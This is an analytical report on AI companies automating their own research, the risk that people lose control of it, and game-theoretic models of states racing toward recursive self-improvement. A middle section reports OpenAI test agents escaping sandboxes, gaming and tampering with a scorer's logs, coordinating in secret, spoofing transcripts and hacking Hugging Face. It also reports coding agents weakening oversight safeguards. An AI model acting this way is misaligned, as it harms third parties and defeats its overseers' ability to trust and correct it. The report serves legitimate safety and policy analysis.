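METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. As a result, outsiders can check METR's conclusions only in part and must trust METR for the rest. States would face the same difficulty with any agreement to limit automated research, because the evidence that best shows how fast a laboratory is moving may also help a rival catch up. A government would be less willing to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see, especially if it suspected a rival of seeking a decisive advantage.

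### How people could lose control of the research

The agents could produce so much work that human approval becomes a formality. If an OpenAI researcher spent two hours a day reading the output of 5.7 days of agent work, they would have less than three minutes for each hour of that work. An Anthropic employee said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".

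Companies have also started using AI to review code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer examines each proposed change to the codebase. In a test on old changes, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The reviewer is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two-thirds and may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code. Some researchers propose comprehension audits to test whether staff still understand their own systems. OpenAI warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

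Research can also move faster than the tests meant to catch dangerous abilities. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks that take people "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

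Even a good test may come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that date. A company progressing at twice its old pace makes as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the acceleration by asking companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

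Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. An AI that does research may write some of its successor's training examples, design its tests and grade its answers. If this AI tends to take shortcuts, its examples may contain them and its grading may reward them. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, would then teach the successor to take shortcuts too. This could happen without any person or AI intending it, and the successor's good scores would make it harder to notice.

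This inheritance is the least documented of the dangers. Anthropic presents it as a possible future and gives no measured case of a flaw growing from one generation to the next. Anthropic considers it equally possible that models will be aligned and capable enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop. It also concedes that people may fail to build the tools needed to tell which of these is happening.

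An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some support to the hopeful view of automated safety research. A team of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise superhuman systems. The score ran from 0%, where the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Automated safety research could therefore produce a method that scores very well on its own test but fails on the systems where it is most needed.

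EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, in an incident the company described in October. If such a change went unnoticed, every model that relied on those safeguards would be less safe, even if it had inherited no flaw itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company used only internally and did not intend to release. The main safeguard in the scientists' Venice plan was a rule that applies only when a developer releases a model, so it would not have covered this prototype.

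METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out their own investigation, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in separate sandboxes, computing environments that should be sealed off from one another. Within four hours they developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

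noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. Not every agent went along. One, whose reasoning appears in a comment on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, judged another agent's uploads to Hugging Face to be malicious and decided not to take part.

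OpenAI missed warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. One was an alert that a security tool raised on 27 June, ten days before the period that the investigators studied, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also got into systems belonging to other outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

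The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can form a misaligned group without being told to. OpenAI had kept the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate, pooled their discoveries and attacked a company unrelated to their task. They used the same skills that make agents useful researchers, such as trying out ideas and building on one another's results. The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so an agent's own record of its work could badly mislead a supervisor who relied on it.

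The agents in this incident used their research to cheat on a test, which is not recursive self-improvement because a false score does not make a model more capable. They did not design a successor, and their apparent aim was a better score, not power or survival. People also did not lose control for good. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the agents' environments, and it later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The incident happened during a hacking test, where attacks may be more likely than in ordinary research. But if agents doing AI research faked their scores in the same way, the company could build its next model on improvements that did not exist.

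The investigators spent six unpaid days at OpenAI. One reader of the forum copy objected to the restrictive terms of their access and wanted a neutral body with the powers of the US air-crash investigation agency. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Then, on 7 August, it found early signs that one of them, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted work on it further. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models. Limiting only the most dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.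 To slow all of it, a government would have to limit computing power for every model, which would set back the company, and any state counting on its lead, much more.

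## The argument that the first state to automate AI research gains a decisive advantage

How much a state would lose by slowing its AI companies depends on how long their lead would otherwise last. Some strategists think the first state to automate AI research could stay ahead for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from public statements by researchers, strategists and company heads. The paper contrasts it with the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect similarly fast progress but think people will lose control of superintelligence, and with the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state dominate the rest.

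### From faster research to a decisive advantage

The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI research, so the number and ability of human researchers no longer limit progress.
2. Research speeds up, and each better model speeds it up further. The state that automates first pulls away from its rivals, even if it started only slightly ahead.
3. The leader sets its AI to work on hacking, weapons and industry, which turns a lead in models into cyber, military and economic strength.
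4. The leader becomes so strong that it could disable a rival's forces, including nuclear forces, at little cost to itself.
5. By using that power, or threatening to, the leader stops every other AI programme, so its rivals never recover.

Supporters think a very small lead could be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage". As Amadori and colleagues note, some supporters hope the leader would never have to attack. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to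 interfere in China's affairs. These supporters regard China as a serious contender and give that as a reason to hurry.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the end point a "strategic monopoly" on power. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its enemies but not safely attack a nuclear power. An AI-built cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power grid and water supply could bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require the means to escape nuclear retaliation, such as sensors that reveal every hidden submarine or a missile defence that stops every warhead.

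Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. They then suppose that this workforce makes AI progress only ten times faster, which allows for large bottlenecks but would still fit a decade of development into a year. They think that even without an intelligence explosion, the leader might outpace its rivals for years or indefinitely.

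Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the prospect of a strategic monopoly would tempt states into a race that would likely end in losing control of AI. They do not recommend trying for one.

### When one improvement leads to more

A small lead widens most easily if improvements in AI research multiply. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, gives a condition for this in terms of the reproduction number:

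R_AI = χa / σ

Here *a* is the recursive gain, or how much a small increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Chi (χ) is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next model. Sigma (σ) measures how quickly further progress becomes harder.

Suppose *a* is 3 and σ is 2. If half the potential gain reaches the next model, R_AI is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75. If the company gets better at testing and adopting its AI's ideas, so that 80% of the gain reaches the next model, R_AI rises to 1.2.

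Gains compound when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1, but progress can be quick in either case. In the basic version of the model, more chips, money or staff speed up research without changing R_AI. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their old rate therefore does not show that R_AI has passed 1. A laboratory could also pass that threshold some time before anyone noticed the acceleration.

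Burtsev also finds a limit on how fast a small advantage can grow. An improvement can't help with the next round of research until a company has built it into a working model. If that takes a time τ (tau), the growth rate can't exceed ln(R_AI)/τ, even with unlimited research effort. With an R_AI of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the advantage would take at least ten months to double. A state trying to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one would need either a high reproduction number or very short development cycles.

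The growth may also stop. As researchers use up the best ideas, σ rises and R_AI falls. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI starts at 0.75, peaks just below 1.06, and is back to about 0.75 by the time AI matches people across a broad range of tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI). A scientific breakthrough could open up new ideas and restart the growth.

Burtsev's scenarios show why people who accept the same mechanism can disagree so much about how much a lead matters. In the weaker scenario, superintelligence arrives almost twelve years after AGI. In the strongest, where *a* is five times higher, it arrives less than six months after. Suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. In the strongest scenario, the leader has superintelligence shortly before the rival has AGI. In the weaker one, both states have AGI for more than eleven years before either has superintelligence,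 so the rival has plenty of time to respond.

Burtsev chose the values to cover a range of outcomes rather than to forecast one, and no one has yet directly measured *a*, χ or σ. The argument for a decisive advantage assumes something close to the strongest scenario, and there is no evidence yet that the real values are that high.

### What happens to a six-month lead

A simple example shows how much the argument depends on these assumptions. State A is six months ahead of state B when it automates its AI research, and it then moves four times as fast. B continues at the old pace and reaches the same point six months later. By then A has made another 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead in ability has quadrupled.

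B now automates its own research and also moves four times as fast, so the gap between them stops growing once it reaches 24 months of progress at the old pace. B needs six months to reach where A is now, but A will have moved on by then, so B still trails by six calendar months, as it did at the start.

If research keeps getting faster, the gap between A and B keeps growing. The table compares research at a steady four times the old pace with research that starts at that pace and doubles in speed every six months. In both cases, B is assumed to go through the same stages as A, six months later.

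| Months since A automated | A's lead at a steady fourfold speed, in months of old-pace progress | A's lead if the speed doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 18 | 24 | 96 |

In both columns, B stays six calendar months behind A. As research speeds up, that lead becomes more valuable, but A gets no more time to use it. Supporters of the dominance doctrine are right that the gap in ability can keep growing, but B can always reach A's current level within six months. A must therefore do something decisive in that time or find a way to keep B from following.

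More compute is one way A could lengthen its lead. If B has too few chips to do better than twice the old pace, its delay grows. A year after B automates, it has only reached the level that A passed twelve months earlier, and it keeps falling further behind. This longer lead would come from A's chips, not from automating first. A state with more chips could use them to stay ahead whether or not both sides agreed to slow down.

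Three months after A automates, B is 15 months behind at the old pace of progress. If B steals A's latest model that day and has the chips to run it, the whole gap disappears. B can also copy A's advances legally, through published research, products and staff who change jobs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so followers would soon be able to afford work that only the leader could afford before.

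In Burtsev's model, ideas that pass between rivals can also speed up the whole field. Suppose two states each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each gains 0.3 from the other's advances. Their combined number is 1.1, which passes the threshold of 1 that neither would reach alone. In one scenario, an open network of laboratories gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though the open laboratories put in less research effort. A state that keeps its work secret might therefore protect its lead but progress more slowly.

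By the same arithmetic, if a limit held both states to the old pace, A would keep its original six-month lead but give up the chance to quadruple it. States would want to check compliance because secret cheating could quickly erase that lead. If B broke the limit on reaching the level at which A could have automated, it would gain three months on A every month and draw level after two. Inspectors would have to catch B within those two months to save A's lead. A review as slow as METR's review of Anthropic's July models, which was published after sixteen weeks, would come too late.

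### Physical and institutional bottlenecks

One objection is that many things a leader would need take longer than six months to build. To illustrate hardware limits, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. A state with just enough compute for AGI would then wait roughly twenty years for superintelligence if its capacity grew by 25% a year. Genewein and colleagues' figures for better hardware and higher spending together imply almost fourfold growth a year, which would cut the wait to about three and a half years. Even then, a rival six months behind would have AGI long before the leader had superintelligence.

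Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could remove these bottlenecks by designing faster chips and improving their production. They also argue that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The second argument is stronger because a state can run a new algorithm on chips it already owns, but needs a factory to make newly designed chips.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations will be a tighter constraint than technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as institutions can change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity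 and the internet.

A new weapon faces similar delays. A state has to test it, manufacture it in quantity, train people to use it and work out how it fits with the rest of its forces. A better AI model would shorten the design stage most, but design may be only a small part of the total time.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI's rapid progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to research. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. They still take recursive self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat the tests with better models. The results count against the claim that AI can already run the whole research process, but they can't show how long AI will remain unable to do so. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, which would make a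 monopoly hard to keep.

A supporter of the dominance doctrine could answer that a government afraid for its survival, unlike a medicines regulator, could waive safety rules, take over factories and accept weapons that sometimes fail. It might also avoid slow institutions altogether, most obviously by hacking, which needs no factory and can start as soon as the attack is ready. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used operating system Linux that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer, and drafted fixes for them.

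The bottlenecks therefore make it unlikely that a state could turn a six-month lead into a new missile defence or a fleet of warships, but they do much less to prevent a sudden advantage in hacking. Even so, a defender with similar AI could find and fix many of the software flaws an attacker would exploit, and a state that was hacked might still have its nuclear weapons.

### Does a lead in models mean military domination?

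To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to prevent almost all retaliation. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack disables 99% of them. The remaining three could still destroy three cities. The attacker would need to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever survived. It also could not rehearse the attack against the real target. A leader who was only fairly confident of success would be taking an enormous risk.

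Supporters of the replacement doctrine doubt that AI will lead to military technology that lets one state prevail over all others. Genewein and colleagues likewise caution that even AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent.

Aschenbrenner argued that the leader's advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and thought robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI might discover weapons that no one has yet imagined. Governments cannot rule this out, but they have no way to estimate how likely it is. The case that the leader could dominate its rivals below the nuclear level is stronger, because it does not require a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. A state that could shut down its rivals' economies might win many disputes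 even if it could not impose its will on everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that threatens to give one state a monopoly, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Amadori and colleagues add that a state could win the race and still be unable to maintain stability at home.

The argument also assumes that the winner controls its own AI. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main disagreement between the dominance and extinction doctrines. If people lose control of the AI, the state that built it gains no advantage from its lead. Optimists expect a concentrated effort to solve the problem in time. In 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical challenges within four years. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think current safeguards are too unreliable even for the first stage of fully automated research. Later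 stages would be harder to study because a failed test could be a disaster.

A government that believes automating AI research first would give it a decisive advantage may do so despite the risk of losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a risk of 10% or more if they thought the alternative was defeat. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. When scientists there feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

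### What governments wrote before 2026

The best-known official proposal for a race came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX Rating", which puts an order ahead of other customers' orders. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, but Congress was not required to act on it.

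Hendrycks and colleagues describe this proposal more dramatically, as a desert compound full of top researchers with the "stated goal" of developing superintelligence to gain a strategic monopoly. The commission mentioned no compound or monopoly in its recommendation, and its stated goal was American leadership in AGI. "Superintelligence" is a fairer description, because the commission defined AGI as systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". But it did not explain how such systems would give the United States lasting power over its rivals, and it did not mention automated AI research in its recommendation. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

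In July 2025 the Trump administration also published a competitive plan for AI, *America's AI Action Plan*. Its official summary describes a race for "global dominance" and says that the United States must have the world's most powerful AI systems. The plan's introduction, excerpted by the think tank CNAS in *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". In a preface quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School, President Donald Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

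This language is close to that of the dominance doctrine, but the policies are broader and more ordinary, including looser regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, and exports of American AI to allies. The summary also says that growth and jobs ultimately come from the uses of technology, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on adoption better than the idea that whoever has the best model wins everything. The plan aims to turn a lead in AI into an "enduring global alliance", and its summary does not propose using that lead to shut down rivals' programmes.

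Trump's Genesis Mission came closer to automated research. The executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research, and seeks a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". It also covers semiconductors, where better designs could give AI research more compute. The order never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and most of the fields it covers are other sciences, such as biotechnology and nuclear energy.

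The Department of Energy (2025) said the mission would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That would be about 7% growth a year, which is ambitious for a whole country's research but far below the tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

China's public plans were mostly about using AI. The United States Studies Centre in Australia traces them to a 2017 plan that aimed to make China a global AI leader by 2030. In August 2025, China's State Council published *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, which called for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also called for AI-driven scientific discovery, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, all of which could support automated AI research, but it set no target date for AGI.

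The State Council also called AI an "international public good" and promised to support open-source models, which other countries can copy. A government trying to keep a decisive lead would have little reason to give its best models away. But a published economic plan would not reveal a secret military programme, so American strategists who expect a race can read the document either as reassurance or as cover for such a programme.

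Neither government's published plans before 2026 set out the whole argument for a decisive advantage. Both governments wanted to lead in AI and expected it to speed up science and strengthen the state. Analysts supplied most of the claims about explosive progress and permanent control, but those claims can still affect what a rival does. A Chinese official who knew the commission's proposal only from *Superintelligence Strategy* would think American advisers had openly called for a monopoly on power. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Trump's language moved closer to the analysts' in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins.

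## A two-player model of the decision to start self-improvement

Whether a state should join a race to automate AI research depends partly on whether its rival will. When Conitzer's working group discussed recursive self-improvement (RSI) at an October 2026 meeting, some people called this choice a Prisoner's Dilemma, and others disagreed. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Conitzer built a small game to find out when the choice fits this definition.

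### Conitzer's game

Two players, which could be states or companies, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, such as the lasting lead that some strategists expect, but also does expected damage *r* to both players. Expected damage is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a disaster 15 times as large as the benefit gives an *r* of 1.5. A player that abstains gets no benefit from its rival's project.

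Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so two projects cause each player 2*r* of damage. The players are in the same position, so one table gives the payoffs for either player.

| | Payoff | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.75 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only this player starts | 1 − *r* | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Only the rival starts | −*r* | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
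| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *r* is 0.25, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. Both start, and each gets 0.5, more than the 0 each would get if both abstained, so a red line would only deprive them of this gain.

When *r* is 0.75, starting is still the better choice for each player. If the rival starts, starting yields −0.5 rather than −0.75, and if the rival abstains, it yields 0.25 rather than 0. But now each player loses 0.5, when both would have got 0 by abstaining, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It arises because a player that starts keeps the whole benefit while its rival suffers half the damage.

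When *r* is 1.5, a player should abstain whatever its rival does, because its own project would do it more harm than good. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast in AI is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view. Conitzer reports that most people at the meeting would have put *r* much higher than 1.5.

### The flammable house

A second project might add no danger, because it might be that either every RSI project would end humanity or none would, and nobody knows which. Each player would then suffer *r* whether one or both of them started. With *r* at 1.5, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

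| | B starts | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −1.5 |
| A abstains | −1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice now depends on B. If B abstains, A should abstain too. If B starts, A faces the damage anyway and may as well start too and take the benefit. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing course alone: both abstain or both start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, and either of whom will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other.

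Conitzer finds it odd that players would reach the bad outcome, since doing nothing seems the natural default, and offers a different story to explain how they might. Two people rent the two halves of a house that may contain extremely flammable materials. Both like to burn candles, but if the house does contain these materials, candles in either half will burn down the whole house. Neither tenant would take that risk if they lived there alone. But if one is already lighting candles, the other gains no safety by giving them up.

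Conitzer thinks the most likely explanation is habit. The tenants have always lit tiny candles that gave off little heat. One day the shops sell only very large ones, but each tenant still expects the other to light them. AI developers may be in a similar position, because they are used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems and expect the same with RSI.

The story also explains why "they will do it anyway" can be a sound reason for each side to start, even though acting on it can ruin both. It is no longer a sound reason once each side believes the other will stop.

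### Between the two extremes

Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two cases but does not work out what happens there. The following calculation extends the game and does not come from Conitzer's paper.

Two projects together do damage of (1 + *k*)*r* to each player. If *k* is 0, the second project adds no damage, and if *k* is 1, it adds as much as the first. When the rival abstains, a player gains by starting if *r* is below 1. When the rival starts, joining brings a benefit of 1 and extra damage of *kr*, so the player gains by joining if *r* is below 1/*k*. Both players are better off when both start than when both abstain if *r* is below 1/(1 + *k*). These three thresholds divide the values of *r* into four ranges.

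| Range of *r* | Example with *k* = 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 + *k*) | Below 0.67 | Both start and both gain |
| 1/(1 + *k*) to 1 | 0.67 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma: both start and both lose |
| 1 to 1/*k* | 1 to 2 | Two stable outcomes: both start or both abstain |
| Above 1/*k* | Above 2 | Both abstain, whatever they expect of each other |

In the model so far, an abstaining state suffers only the damage from its rival's project. Many strategists fear that it would also fall under the rival's power. Let *L* be this additional loss. A state that joins the race avoids *L* as well as gaining the benefit, so the last threshold rises from 1/*k* to (1 + *L*)/*k*, or from 2 to 4 when *k* is 0.5 and *L* is 1. The other thresholds do not change.

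Fear of falling behind can make a race possible without making it inevitable. If *k* is 1, *L* is 1 and *r* is 1.5, a state whose rival races will race too, because racing gives it −2 and abstaining gives it −2.5. If *L* were 0, it would abstain. But even with *L* at 1, mutual restraint is stable, because a state that broke it would get −0.5 instead of 0.

The result is different if states also want to dominate. Suppose whatever the abstaining state loses goes to its rival, so starting alone brings a benefit of 2 instead of 1. With the same *r*, a lone starter gets 0.5, more than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is then no longer stable, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether governments want supremacy for themselves or only want to deny it to others.

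### When assurance is enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that states mainly want to survive. The case for a race rests on the premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper argues that these same premises make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. An advance sudden enough to give one state dominance would also be the hardest to control. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy. In Conitzer's terms, the benefit and the damage grow together, so a bigger prize does not necessarily lower *r*.

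Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They infer that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect, and that states would rarely need to enforce an agreement.

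The 11% comes from the very high value that the example gives to mutual restraint. The extended version of Conitzer's game shows how the answer varies. If a state thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will secretly start, it should abstain only while

*q* < (*r* − 1) / (*r*(1 − *k*) + *L*)

Suppose a second project adds no danger, so *k* is 0. If *r* is 1.5 and falling behind brings no additional loss (*L* is 0), a state can tolerate a one-in-three chance that its rival is cheating. If *L* rises to 1, it can tolerate only one in five. With *L* still at 1, it can tolerate one in two if *r* is 3, but only about one in twenty if *r* is 1.1. Inspections must therefore be most thorough when governments think the danger only slightly outweighs the benefit, and can be less thorough when governments think it far outweighs the benefit.

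*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, expresses the threshold for mutual restraint as a chance of losing control. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes no sense unless that chance is well above 50%, because a state that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. In the post's model, the threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. If it would be nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough to make mutual restraint stable, and at 99 times, 1% is enough. The threshold does not depend on how much a state would lose by coming second. But Ash's worry still matters, because the more a state would lose, the surer it must be that its rival is complying.

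Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states can get this assurance. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's finding that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would largely avoid this problem because it would need huge new data centres, which satellites could see and states could keep separate from other military computing. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

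A limit on automated AI research would be harder to check than they suggest. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether people or AI agents are directing the experiments inside. Closer inspection would bring back the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Assurance can also fail when a state thinks its rival will go ahead. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the system. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision, even though the risk of losing control would still be 10%.

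### When a limit needs penalties

If *r* is between 1/(1 + *k*) and 1, a state that is certain its rival will abstain still gains 1 − *r* by starting. To prevent this, a treaty would have to impose a penalty larger than that gain. With *r* at 0.75, the penalty must exceed 0.25. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.5.

The loss of market access that the Venice scientists proposed could be such a penalty, but only if it took effect before the violator gained a decisive advantage.

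Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar division in a RAND study about how fast to develop AI. In their model, one of two countries is sure to develop AGI, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

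(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that the slower country has a one-in-four chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's expected payoff by 2. If the shared risk lowers that payoff by less than 2, both countries accelerate. If the reduction is larger, they can keep to the normal pace as long as each trusts the other to do so. A treaty could therefore help by making second place more attractive, for example by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits.

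### When governments disagree about the danger

Two governments may disagree about *r*. Suppose A believes it is 1.5 and B believes it is 0.75. B will start regardless of what A does. If a second project adds no danger, A will start too. If the second adds as much danger as the first, A will abstain and suffer the damage from B's project, unless A expects to lose at least 0.5 by falling behind.

One optimistic government can thus start a race that the other would rather avoid, and A cannot prevent this by promising to abstain. A could instead pay B to abstain. B expects to gain only 0.25 by breaking mutual restraint, while A expects to lose at least 0.5 if B does so. If they measure gains and losses on the same scale, a payment of 0.4 would leave both better off. A could also threaten a penalty or show B its evidence about the danger.

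Outsiders can only guess what value real governments give *r*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A Chinese official might take Trump's talk of winning as a sign that the United States puts *r* below 1. But slogans are weak evidence, and governments have reasons to mislead. For example, a government that hopes for a payment may pretend to be less worried than it is. Even if both governments privately put *r* at 1.5, they may race if each thinks the other is too likely to start.

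A difference in strength can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. If the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good, the paper's values for well-informed rivals put two equally strong states in a Stag Hunt, where a mutual pause is stable.

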